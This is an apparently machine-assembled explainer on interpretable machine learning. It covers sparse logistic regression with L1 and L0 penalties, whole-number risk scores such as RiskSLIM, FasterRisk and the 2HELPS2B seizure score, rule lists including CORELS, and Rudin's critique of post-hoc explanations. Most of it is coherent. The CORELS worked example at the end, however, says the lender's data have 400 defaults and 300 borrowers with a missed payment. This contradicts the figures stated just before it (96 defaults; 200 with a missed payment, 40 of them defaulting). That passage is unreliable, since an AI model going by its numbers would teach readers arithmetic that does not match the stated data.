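# Sparse logistic regression, rule lists and decision sets: how they work and why they need meaningful features

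## What it means for a model to be its own explanation

Sparse logistic regression, rule lists and decision sets are classifiers small enough for a person to read in full. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants likely to default and those likely to repay. Researchers call these models inherently interpretable, meaning that their designers constrained their form so that people can follow how they compute a prediction. Lenders already use such models. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

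A classifier starts from a table of past cases. Each row describes one case, such as one borrower. Most columns are features, the model's input variables, which in FICO's case include the debt ratio, the number of late payments and the average age of a person's accounts. One column holds the label, the outcome to predict, which here is whether the borrower defaulted. A training algorithm searches for a model that fits some of the rows, called the training data. A model can fit those rows by picking up coincidences that won't recur, so developers keep other rows, the test data, out of training and measure performance on them. As Lipton points out, developers usually split the table at random, so a good test result is weak evidence of how the model will perform on future borrowers who differ from the ones in the table.

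Many comparisons of classifiers use AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a model that predicts loan defaults, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC depends heavily on which cases are in the test data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from fertility medicine in which a large number of obvious cases inflated a reported AUC.

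### One loan problem in three forms

A hypothetical lender knows three yes/no features of each applicant: missed a payment, high debt, and new job. A weighted sum gives each feature a number of points.

```
missed a payment    2 points
high debt           1 point
new job             1 point
Predict default at 2 points or more.
```

Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. A rule list uses if-then statements in a fixed order for the same problem, and the first one that applies determines the prediction.

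```
IF missed a payment      THEN predict default
ELSE IF NOT high debt    THEN predict repayment
ELSE IF new job          THEN predict default
ELSE                     predict repayment
```

A decision set also consists of if-then rules, but they have no order. A default class covers everyone whom no rule covers.

```
IF missed a payment         THEN predict default
IF high debt AND new job    THEN predict default
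If no rule applies, predict repayment.
```

Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of applicant, and the models make the same prediction for all eight, but they read differently. In the weighted sum, every feature counts for every applicant, and a missed payment weighs as much as the other two features together. In the rule list, the order matters. The second line alone would be wrong about an applicant with low debt and a missed payment, but the first line has already decided that case. Each rule in the decision set can be understood on its own. An applicant with all three features satisfies both rules, which is harmless here because both predict default. If they predicted different outcomes, the model would need a way to choose between them. A real lender might have forty columns. Models of these families stay readable by using only a few of them, a property called sparsity.

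Suppose an applicant has high debt and a new job but no missed payment, and asks why the lender refused her. With the weighted sum, the answer is that she got one point for high debt and one for the new job. With the rule list, the answer is that the first two lines did not apply to her and the third did. With the decision set, the answer is the second rule. Each answer is the computation that produced the refusal, so nobody has to build a separate explanation. This is what Rudin (2018) means in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* by saying that interpretable models "provide their own explanations".

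The explanation of a single decision can be much shorter than the model. Rudin describes a lender that must justify refusals but not approvals. Its model refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as having four or more bad past trades. Even if the list had hundreds of conditions, the lender would only need to show a refused client one that she meets.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

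The alternative is to use a model that nobody can read and to explain it later. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if a company keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, seems to be a black box only because it is secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

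A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second method that approximates the black box. LIME, a well-known example, builds a simple linear equation that approximates the black box for a limited range of circumstances, then uses it to identify the features that mattered most for the decision in question (Fleisher, 2022, *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*). The result looks much like the lender's table of points, but the black box made the decision without using it.

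Rudin objects that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal the original, and one could use the explanation instead. The original would then have been interpretable all along. So an explanation of a true black box has to differ from it somewhere, and the reader generally can't tell where. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) likewise says that if the explanatory model is completely faithful, the original is by definition no longer a black box and needs no explaining.

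An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin argues that a user who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box either.

She has another worry, which applies even when the predictions agree. I think it is more important for anyone who has to give reasons.

If the lender's secret model is the table of points and an outsider explains it with the rule list, the two give the same decision for every possible applicant. But a new job has no effect in the rule list when debt is low, while in the table it always adds a point. An applicant with low debt who concluded from the list that her new job was irrelevant would be wrong about the model that scored her.

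The same thing may have happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race was a factor in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can use race even if the original uses only age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues say it is unclear whether COMPAS itself depends on race.

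Some explanations also leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network. Rudin shows that the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", computed for one photograph of a dog, look essentially the same. The maps show where the network found its evidence, but not how it used that evidence.

### How far the objection reaches

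Philosophers have mostly disputed the inference that an imperfect explanation is untrustworthy. Fleisher compares post-hoc explanations to idealised scientific models, which are deliberately inaccurate but still help people understand their subject. In his view, an explanation doesn't need perfect fidelity to the model or a similar algorithm. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone isn't a fault, but asks which falsehoods are harmless. The ideal gas law treats particles as if they never interacted, which is harmless at low pressure and high temperature because the interactions barely affect the result. A Dutch pollution model made a more harmful assumption, that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, and so put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance methods, LIME and its relatives, often fail as idealisations. Fleisher's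 defence therefore still holds in principle, but it is much weaker for the methods people actually use.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies differently, arguing that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so accepting it is analogous to accepting a simplified explanation of a black box. This conflates two gaps that Sullivan distinguishes, one between a model and the world and the other between an explanation and a model. The lender's points may be quite wrong about borrowers, but someone who works through them is still right about how the lender decides. A post-hoc explanation leaves the gap between the model and the world unchanged and adds one between the explanation and the model.

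Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured the size of the added gap in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They took the output of four post-hoc methods on 13 real datasets, turned it into one curve per feature, and added the curves up to make a new predictor. The best predictor came from SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the features. It reached an AUC of 0.895, against an average of 0.917 for the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin but don't settle the question. However, the SHAP predictor accounted for only about 82% of the variance in the black boxes' scores, even after they refitted the weight of each curve. An explanation can apparently rank cases nearly as well as the black box and still miss a fair amount of what the black box computes. Selbæk and Hammer also concede that their measure doesn't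 test whether people can understand an explanation, so a method that spread its content over forty features would score well and still be useless to a practitioner.

For some purposes the approximation is good enough. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they had saliency maps than with the black box alone. They also cite studies in which explanations increased people's over-reliance on the machine, or made human and machine together perform worse than with no explanation. Rudin's argument shows that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, but this doesn't fully support the title of her paper, because whether the omission matters depends on the use. A radiologist can use an incomplete explanation to decide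 when to overrule a system, but it isn't enough for an applicant who wants the actual reason for a refusal. For her, a readable model is the better choice wherever one predicts well enough, which Rudin believes is usual for data of this kind.

### Following the whole and understanding the parts

Rudin holds that there can't be a general definition of an interpretable model, because interpretability depends on the domain. For tables of data, using few features usually helps, since people can hold only a handful of things in mind at once. In other fields, the useful constraint might be a law of physics, or a requirement that predicted risk never fall as some feature rises. Sparsity doesn't help with photographs, and Rudin and colleagues question whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

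What counts as an explanation depends on the reader as well as the field. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose. Their worked example is PREDICT, a 12-predictor model of heart-disease risk used by about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. They wrote their explanation of it for academics who know predictive models, and a patient would need a different one.

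Lipton had earlier split the idea of a readable model into parts, and two of them matter here. A model has simulatability if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The loan models pass easily. Lipton doesn't define "reasonable", but human capacity is limited enough that a very long rule list or a linear model with thousands of features would fail under any definition. He therefore denies that linear models or rule-based systems are inherently interpretable. A compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list.

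The other property, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. One test in a decision tree, for example, might be explained as "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton notes that this requirement disqualifies some models with "highly engineered or anonymous features". Developers compute engineered features from other columns, perhaps in several steps of rescaling and combining, and anonymous features are those that no longer have names.

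A model can have either property without the other. If we rename the lender's features V1, V2 and V3, the decision set becomes "if V1, predict default; if V2 and V3, predict default". Anyone can work through it in seconds, so it is still simulatable, but the refused applicant learns only that V2 and V3 were both "yes". Merry and colleagues describe the opposite failure. In a regression with 10,000 features, each coefficient is easy to interpret as a fixed contribution per unit of its feature, but knowing that all 10,000 contributions are added together gives most people no grasp of the model. With five features, knowing this is enough. Sorting the features into meaningful groups might make the large model understandable, but such groups may not exist for automatically generated features.

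Sparsity therefore makes a model simulatable but does not make it more decomposable. Pursuing accuracy can even make a model less decomposable. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily hand-engineered features to perform as well as neural networks, which take raw or lightly processed inputs. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) likewise write that a linear model's interpretability depends on how meaningful its inputs are as well as on its size, and they give pixels as an example of inputs that make it hard to interpret.

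All three loan models explain their decisions only in terms of features. The points and rules don't show how much debt counts as high, how long a job counts as new, or why people who have missed a payment default more often. The reader has to know these things already or find them out elsewhere.

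## Sparse logistic regression and point scores

The lender's table of points sorts applicants into two classes. Logistic regression goes further and gives each applicant a probability of default. It works with odds, which are the probability that a person defaults divided by the probability that she doesn't. A risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one default for every four repayments. The model computes the natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, as a weighted sum of the features. The lender's model might look like this:

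```
log-odds of default =  -3
                       + 1.2  if missed a payment
                       + 0.9  if high debt
                       + 0.5  if new job
```

Statisticians call 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5 the coefficients and -3 the intercept. Another formula turns the log-odds into a probability:

```
probability = 1 / (1 + exp(-log-odds))
```

An applicant with none of the features has log-odds of -3, which is a risk of 4.7%. An applicant with a missed payment and high debt has log-odds of -3 + 1.2 + 0.9 = -0.9, which is a risk of about 29%. If the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 12%, this model leads to the same decision as the table of points for all eight kinds of applicant.

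A missed payment adds 1.2 to the log-odds of default, which multiplies any applicant's odds by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. Its effect on the probability depends on the applicant's other features. It raises the probability from 4.7% to 14% for an applicant with no other features, and from 17% to 40% for one with high debt and a new job. Multiplying the second applicant's probability by 3.3, instead of the odds, would wrongly give about 56%. The coefficient compares people who are alike in the model's other features, and it can be unstable or misleading when features overlap.

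### How training chooses the coefficients

Training needs a measure of how badly a model fits the past cases. For logistic regression this is the logistic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose the model gave a borrower a 29% risk. If she defaulted, the loss is 1.24, and if she repaid, it is 0.34. Had the model given her a 1% risk before she defaulted, the loss would be 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. With y = 1 for a default and y = -1 for a repayment, the formula is:

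```
loss for one borrower = log(1 + exp(-y * log-odds))
```

Training looks for the coefficients with the lowest average loss. Ustun and Rudin (2016) found in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that models with a lower loss tend to have a higher AUC and better calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 29% of the applicants with a predicted risk of 29% default. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because doubling everyone's predicted odds would leave the AUC unchanged.

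### The L1 penalty

With forty columns, minimising the loss alone would usually give every column a non-zero coefficient. The most common remedy is the L1 penalty, also called the lasso, which charges for the total size of the coefficients:

```
minimise   average loss + lambda * (sum of the absolute coefficients)
```

The developer chooses lambda, and a higher value leaves fewer features in the model. The penalty usually doesn't apply to the intercept. *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets* (Raff and Holt, 2026) reports that today's leading open-source solvers all use coordinate descent, which adjusts one coefficient at a time.

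Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 borrowers, of whom 96 defaulted. We use only two features to keep the arithmetic short. Each is present in 200 borrowers, and the two are unrelated.

| Feature | Defaults among the 200 with it | Defaults among the 800 without it | Coefficient with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 40 | 56 | 1.2 |
| New job | 27 | 69 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the coefficient each feature would get if it were the only one in the model. With lambda set to 0.01, coordinate descent proceeds as follows.

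1. Both coefficients start at zero. The intercept alone gives everyone a risk of 9.6%.
2. The algorithm takes up the new job. The model predicts 19.2 defaults among the 200 borrowers with new jobs, but 27 occurred. Dividing the shortfall of 7.8 by the 1,000 borrowers gives 0.0078, which is how steeply the average loss would fall if the coefficient rose.
3. It divides this slope by a bound on how sharply the loss curves. The bound is a quarter of the share of borrowers with the feature, or 0.05, so the suggested coefficient is 0.0078 / 0.05 = 0.156.
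4. It then applies soft-thresholding, which moves the suggested value towards zero by lambda divided by the same bound, here 0.2, and stops at zero rather than crossing it. Since 0.156 is less than 0.2, the new job keeps a coefficient of exactly zero.
5. For missed payments, the model predicts 19.2 defaults and 40 occurred. The slope is 0.0208, the suggested value is 0.416, and soft-thresholding leaves 0.216.
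6. The algorithm readjusts the intercept and goes through the features again, until nothing changes.

The penalty sets the small coefficient for new jobs to zero, but it also cuts the large one for missed payments from 1.2 to 0.67. A missed payment now only doubles the odds of default. The model gives borrowers with a missed payment a risk of 15%, although 20% of them defaulted.

Both effects come from the same rule. Raff and Holt explain that, at the solution, a coefficient is exactly zero if the slope of the loss is smaller than the penalty weight, lambda. The slope for new jobs is 0.0078, below the penalty weight of 0.01, so its coefficient is zero. The coefficient for missed payments rises only until the remaining slope has fallen to 0.01, when the model still predicts ten too few defaults. Raising lambda to remove more features therefore also shrinks the coefficients of those that remain.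 The penalty also depends on the features' units, so developers usually rescale the features first.

Some shrinkage is useful when there are few cases, because large coefficients may reflect coincidences. It becomes a problem when the developer wants a very small model. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with data on crime in 1,993 cities, described by 100 features. The example uses linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a probability. The model with all 100 features fitted the data well but was hard to read. Raising the L1 penalty until four features remained made the model readable, but it fitted poorly. A developer can undo the shrinkage by refitting the surviving features without the penalty, but this doesn't help if the lasso kept the wrong features.

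### The L0 penalty

The L0 penalty charges a fixed price for each feature in the model, however large its coefficient:

```
minimise   average loss + lambda0 * (number of non-zero coefficients)
```

For the lender's 1,000 borrowers, including missed payments lowers the average loss by about 0.013, and including new jobs lowers it by about 0.002. With an L0 penalty of 0.005 per feature, the best model keeps missed payments and drops new jobs, as the lasso did. However, missed payments now get their full coefficient of 1.2, and the predicted risk for borrowers who missed payments is 20%, which matches their actual default rate. Essafri, Calatroni and Soubies (2026) state in *Relax and Follow* that, in general, once the set of features is fixed, the best coefficients don't depend on the L0 penalty. Developers sometimes add a penalty on the squared coefficients to limit overfitting, which does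 shrink them.

The disadvantage is that the L0 objective is harder to minimise. The lasso's objective has a single valley, so an algorithm can find the bottom by going downhill. The L0 objective jumps each time a coefficient leaves zero, and the best set of four features may not be part of the best set of five. Minimising the L0 objective is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. With 57 features, there are about 4.2 million sets of five.

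Branch and bound is an exact method that finds the best model without trying every possible one. It divides the possible models into groups, such as those with and without a given feature, and computes a lower bound on the objective for each group. If that bound is higher than the objective of the best model found so far, the method discards the whole group. Once no remaining group could contain a better model, the best one found is provably optimal. Essafri and colleagues say this works for problems of moderate size.

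### Whole-number points

A point score lets people estimate a risk by adding small whole numbers and looking up the total. This is useful because most people can't compute an exponential in their heads. Ernest Burgess published a point score for parole in 1928, with totals from 0 to 21, and doctors have used the Apgar score for newborns since the 1950s.

The lender can turn its logistic model into such a score by letting one point stand for 0.4 of log-odds. Dividing the coefficients by 0.4 gives 3, 2.25 and 1.25, which round to 3, 2 and 1. The log-odds are now -3 + 0.4 × points.

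| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 4.7% | 6.9% | 10% | 14% | 20% | 27% | 35% |

An applicant with a missed payment and high debt gets 5 points, and her predicted risk falls from 29% to about 27%. The biggest change is for applicants with all three features, whose predicted risk falls from 40% to 35%. The score also gives 3 points to both applicants whose only feature is a missed payment and applicants with high debt and a new job. In the original model, their predicted risks were 14% and 17%, respectively.

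These errors are small because 0.4 happens to suit the coefficients. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where rounding works badly. A lasso model with the coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 has already lost accuracy through shrinkage. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns these coefficients into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so half of the features disappear and the other three count equally.

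### Searching for the best score

Ustun and Rudin's RiskSLIM method avoids rounding by considering only scores with whole-number points. It minimises the average logistic loss plus an L0 penalty, and each feature can have between -5 and 5 points. The developer can add other requirements, such as at most five features or at most three cut-offs for age.

RiskSLIM uses branch and bound with lower bounds that are quick to compute. The logistic loss is bowl-shaped, so a flat plane that touches it at one point never rises above it elsewhere. RiskSLIM replaces the loss with the highest of many such planes, which gives a problem that standard software solves quickly. Because the planes never rise above the true loss, the solution gives a valid lower bound. RiskSLIM adds a plane each time it reaches a new whole-number score, which tightens the approximation around that score. It uses the training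 data only to compute the planes, so the time for that step grows in proportion to the number of cases. If time runs out before it completes the proof, RiskSLIM reports an optimality gap, the largest share by which a better score could still reduce the objective.

A proof of optimality is useful to the developer even when the score is bad, because it rules out a poor search as the cause. She then knows that more searching under the same requirements won't find a better fit to the training data, so she has to relax a requirement or find better features.

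Ustun and Rudin tested RiskSLIM on six datasets, with at most five features per score and 20 minutes of computing time. The simplest method they compared it with was penalised logistic regression with each coefficient rounded to the nearest whole number.

| What the score predicts | Features available | AUC, rounded | AUC, RiskSLIM | Calibration error, rounded | Calibration error, RiskSLIM | Optimality gap |
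|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 36 | 0.787 | 0.854 | 10.5% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Breast cancer | 14 | 0.832 | 0.843 | 10.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 113 | 0.890 | 0.989 | 22.1% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Rearrest after prison | 48 | 0.555 | 0.699 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Spam | 57 | 0.620 | 0.928 | 15.0% | 11.7% | 27.8% |
| Response to bank marketing | 57 | 0.574 | 0.760 | 2.6% | 1.3% | 3.5% |

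RiskSLIM did better on all six datasets, but it completed the proof on only two of them, and the gap of 27.8% for spam is large. Naive rounding is also a weak baseline. For bank marketing, it rounded every coefficient of the final model to zero. Ustun and Rudin also built a much stronger baseline, which fits 1,100 penalised models, rounds them all, improves each rounded score through small changes that reduce the loss, and keeps the best. Its AUC was within 0.023 of RiskSLIM's on every dataset and equal on two. Most of the improvement over naive rounding therefore seems to come from trying many scores and checking the loss while choosing the points, which doesn't require a proof. Ustun and Rudin found that RiskSLIM's advantage grows when a score has to meet complicated requirements.

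FasterRisk, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives up the proof and searches for good scores in three stages.

1. It builds a sparse logistic model one feature at a time. At each size it keeps the ten best models found so far and tries to extend each of them, a procedure called beam search. This can miss the best model if none of the good smaller models leads to it.
2. It swaps single features in and out to collect other models that fit almost as well.
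3. It multiplies the coefficients of each model by up to 20 different numbers and rounds them one at a time, so that later roundings can compensate for earlier ones. It keeps the version with the lowest loss.

The multiplier sets the value of a point. The lender's score uses a multiplier of 2.5, so each point adds 1/2.5, or 0.4, to the log-odds. RiskSLIM has no multiplier, so each of its points adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. The lender's score is therefore outside the set of scores that RiskSLIM searches. This explains why FasterRisk had the higher AUC in Liu and colleagues' comparison, even though RiskSLIM searches for a provable optimum. That optimum is the best fit to the training data among only the scores that RiskSLIM allows.

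FasterRisk also scales better than RiskSLIM. With a 15-minute limit, RiskSLIM ran out of time on the COMPAS data for scores with more than two features, and on FICO's credit data for scores with more than one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many correlated features in both datasets. FasterRisk finished within minutes and still did better when they gave RiskSLIM an hour.

FasterRisk returns a collection of scores for the user to choose from. Liu and colleagues show two such scores for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant, with test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. Both give 4 points for an irregular shape, 2 for a spiculated (spiky) margin and 3 for an age of at least 60, and both subtract 5 for a clearly defined margin. One also subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, while the other adds a point for an age of at least 45. The two perform almost equally well on the data, so a radiologist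 can pick the one that makes more medical sense.

### What solvers can handle now

Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the time needed to prove that a model is optimal. *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (Liu, Shafiee and Lodi, 2025) computes the lower bounds faster for a family of models that includes logistic regression, by replacing a slow optimisation problem with a series of quick steps. The same three researchers then adapted the approach to graphics processors in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026). They tried to certify ten-feature models on synthetic data with up to 16,000 features, and logistic models on a real dataset with 91,598 features, compared with 113 in RiskSLIM's largest test. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) speeds up the search further by running branch and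 bound in parallel.

These newer methods allow fractional coefficients, so the developer still has to convert them into points. Proof that a model is the best fit also means less than it seems to when features far outnumber cases. The dataset with 91,598 features has only 1,950 cases, so the provably best fit may be due in large part to coincidence.

*Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (Shiina, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) builds whole-number scores by maximising a lower bound on AUC instead of minimising the logistic loss. It also limits the number of questions a user has to answer. For example, four age bands count as four yes/no features, but a nurse only has to ask the patient's age once. The method took at most a few minutes and often had a higher AUC than the simpler methods it was compared with. Essafri and colleagues' method for L0 problems, which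 doesn't prove that its solution is optimal, follows the best model it finds as the penalty per feature changes. In their tests, it consistently outperformed L0Learn, an established solver.

The lasso is still the practical choice for very large data. Raff and Holt use it to detect malware from short sequences of bytes, and one of their public test sets has 350,000 cases and 16.6 million features. They found that LIBLINEAR, which is more than ten years old, was still the fastest and most reliable solver overall, because researchers had tested newer solvers mainly with penalties so strong that only about 100 features remained in the model. They say the best accuracy in practice usually requires a much weaker penalty. A weaker penalty keeps more features, so a model that ignores almost all of 16 million features can still be too long to read, and few people could say what a given sequence of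 bytes means.

### A score in clinical use

Some critically ill patients have seizures without visible convulsions. Doctors detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but recording for days is laborious and expensive. In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates how likely a patient is to have a seizure from six features. According to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, one feature is the patient's history of seizures and the other five are EEG patterns defined in a standard terminology. Brief rhythmic discharges count 2 points and each other feature counts 1.

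QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, an online calculator for doctors, lists the risk of a seizure within 72 hours for each total.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

Setting the log-odds of a seizure to the score minus 3 gives these probabilities, so each point multiplies the odds by 2.7. A doctor can recompute the table from that formula. An EEG specialist also knows what each pattern looks like and why it is worrying. A patient's relative could check the addition but would learn little from a phrase like "lateralized periodic discharges".

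The developers used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients. *2HELPS2B model identifies seizure risk in critically ill* (Medical Xpress, 2017) gives an AUC of 0.819 and an average calibration error of 2.7% for the final model. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on an independent group of patients, which is stronger evidence than a test on a random split of one table. An earlier conference abstract, *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction* (Subramaniam, Struck and colleagues, 2019), gives the group's size as 2,111, with a median of 48 hours of EEG. According to *Scoring system predicts seizure risk in hospitalized patients* (University of Wisconsin-Madison School of Medicine and Public Health, 2020), a statement from the lead researcher's own institution, the score accurately predicted which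 patients were in danger.

The validation study also examined how long an EEG recording must be for the score to be reliable, and QxMD advises 24 hours of EEG for scores of 2 or more. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a three-site hospital system that has since added the score to its EEG reports. QxMD warns against using the score for patients recovering from cardiac arrest or admitted for planned epilepsy monitoring. Researchers have also studied whether it could predict recovery of consciousness or death, and they conclude in *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* that their findings don't justify using it alone for that purpose.

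## Rule lists

Ronald Rivest defined rule lists in *Learning Decision Lists* (1987), and some researchers still call them decision lists. As in the lender's example, the first rule whose condition is true decides the case, and a default prediction applies if no condition is true. A condition is one or more yes/no tests joined by "and". *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) describes the size of a list by two numbers, the most rules it may have and the most tests in any condition. The lender's list has three rules with one test each.

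Every rule list is a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, and every decision tree has an equivalent rule list (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*). A rule list is a one-sided tree because a "yes" always ends the questioning and a "no" leads to the next rule.

### Where the conditions come from

Most of the algorithms below choose rules from a fixed pool of candidate conditions, which the developer prepares through binarisation and rule mining.

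Binarisation turns a feature into yes/no tests. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015), Letham, Rudin and colleagues divided numerical features either into familiar ranges, such as ages 40 to 49 and 50 to 59, or into quartiles. Pellegrina and Vandin cut each numerical feature at four evenly spaced quantiles and made an "at least" test and a "below" test for each cut, so age alone would give eight tests. A rule list can only use the cuts it is given. If a lender cuts age only at 30 and 50, no algorithm can produce a rule about people under 25, even if the data strongly support one.

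Rule mining combines the tests into candidate conditions. Frequent itemset mining, the usual method, finds every combination that applies to enough cases and doesn't contain too many tests. One result might be "diabetes and heart disease". Letham and colleagues say it doesn't matter which mining algorithm is used for yes/no features, because all of the algorithms return the same complete set of combinations.

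Even a small pool of candidate conditions allows a huge number of lists. In the recidivism data discussed below, 13 yes/no features gave an average of 122 conditions. There are about 1.8 million ways to choose and order three of these, and about 25 billion ways to choose and order five. Many older algorithms are therefore greedy, meaning they add whichever rule looks best at the moment and don't search much further. They can miss the best list because it may not contain the rules that look best on their own.

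### Bayesian rule lists

The lists that Letham and colleagues build give a probability for each rule instead of a yes or no. Their introductory example predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic:

```
IF adult AND male       THEN chance of survival 21%
ELSE IF third class     THEN chance of survival 44%
ELSE IF first class     THEN chance of survival 96%
ELSE                    chance of survival 88%
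```

The 44% is the survival rate of third-class women and children only, because the first rule has already covered the men.

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which gives each possible list a probability before using any outcomes. The developer chooses how many rules she expects in the list and how many tests she expects in each rule. If she expects three rules, the prior makes a length of three about 277 times as probable as a length of ten, so a ten-rule list must fit the data much better than a three-rule list to end up more probable. The method estimates each rule's probability from the training cases that reach it, adding one imaginary case for each outcome. If 40 of 200 borrowers defaulted, the estimate is 41/202, or 20.3%. The imaginary cases barely change this estimate, but they prevent a rule that covers three people from predicting a risk of 0% or 100%.

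There are too many lists to score them all, so the algorithm takes a random walk among them. At each step it proposes to move, add or remove one rule, and it accepts or rejects the proposal so that, in the long run, it visits lists in proportion to their probability. The developer can then pick one probable list or average the predictions of many. Nobody can read hundreds of lists at once, though, so averaging gives up the method's main advantage.

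Letham and colleagues used the method to predict the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors estimate this risk with CHADS2, a score that gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or similar event. Letham and colleagues' list was more accurate than CHADS2, and they judged it equally interpretable. Some of the improvement may come from the data and not from the rules, because they trained the list on 12,586 patients with 4,148 features to choose from, while CHADS2 uses five features and was developed with data from 1,733 patients. Their comparison with other machine-learning methods is a fairer test of rule lists, and the list matched those methods in accuracy.

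### Falling rule lists

Wang and Rudin introduced falling rule lists in 2015. The risk in an ordinary rule list can rise or fall from one line to the next, but in a falling rule list it must decrease down the list. Angelino and colleagues say this ordering makes it easier to assess whether someone belongs to a high-risk group. For example, a doctor looking only for patients with a risk above 20% can stop reading at the first line with a lower risk.

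The Titanic list almost meets this requirement if we turn it into risks of death, which are 79%, 56%, 4% and 12%. Only the last risk, from the default line, is higher than the one before it.

### How CORELS finds the best list

A random walk may find a good list, but it can't show whether a better one exists. CORELS, the algorithm of Angelino and colleagues, finds the list with the lowest value of an objective and proves that no other list has a lower one:

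```
minimise   share of training cases misclassified + lambda * (number of rules)
```

The default prediction doesn't count as a rule. With lambda at 0.01 and 1,000 people, each rule adds the same penalty as 10 errors, so an extra rule must correct at least 10 errors to offset its penalty. Each rule predicts the more common outcome among the training cases that reach it, so CORELS doesn't have to search for the predictions.

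This objective works badly when the outcome is rare. Of the lender's 1,000 borrowers, 200 had missed a payment and 40 of these defaulted. A rule that predicted default for all 200 would correct 40 errors and add 160. The best list for these data has no rules and predicts repayment for everyone.

CORELS uses branch and bound, the same general method as RiskSLIM, and builds lists from the top down.

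1. It starts with the empty list, which predicts repayment for everyone. This makes 400 errors, so the objective is 0.40.
2. It tries "missed a payment" as the first rule. The rule covers 300 borrowers, 250 of whom defaulted, so it predicts default and makes 50 errors. Another 150 borrowers defaulted among the remaining 700, for whom the list predicts repayment. The objective is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.21, the best so far.
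3. It computes a lower bound for all lists that begin with this rule. Later rules can't undo the 50 errors, but they might classify the other 700 borrowers perfectly. The bound is therefore 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. Since this is below 0.21, longer lists that begin with this rule are still worth trying.
4. It tries "new job" as the first rule. The rule covers 500 borrowers, 230 of whom defaulted, so it predicts repayment and makes 230 errors. The lower bound is 0.24, which is worse than the 0.21 that CORELS has already achieved. It discards every list that begins with this rule.

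With 122 candidate conditions, the comparison in step 4 would remove about 1.7 million lists of up to four rules. CORELS continues until it has evaluated or discarded every list.

Several other bounds speed up the search.

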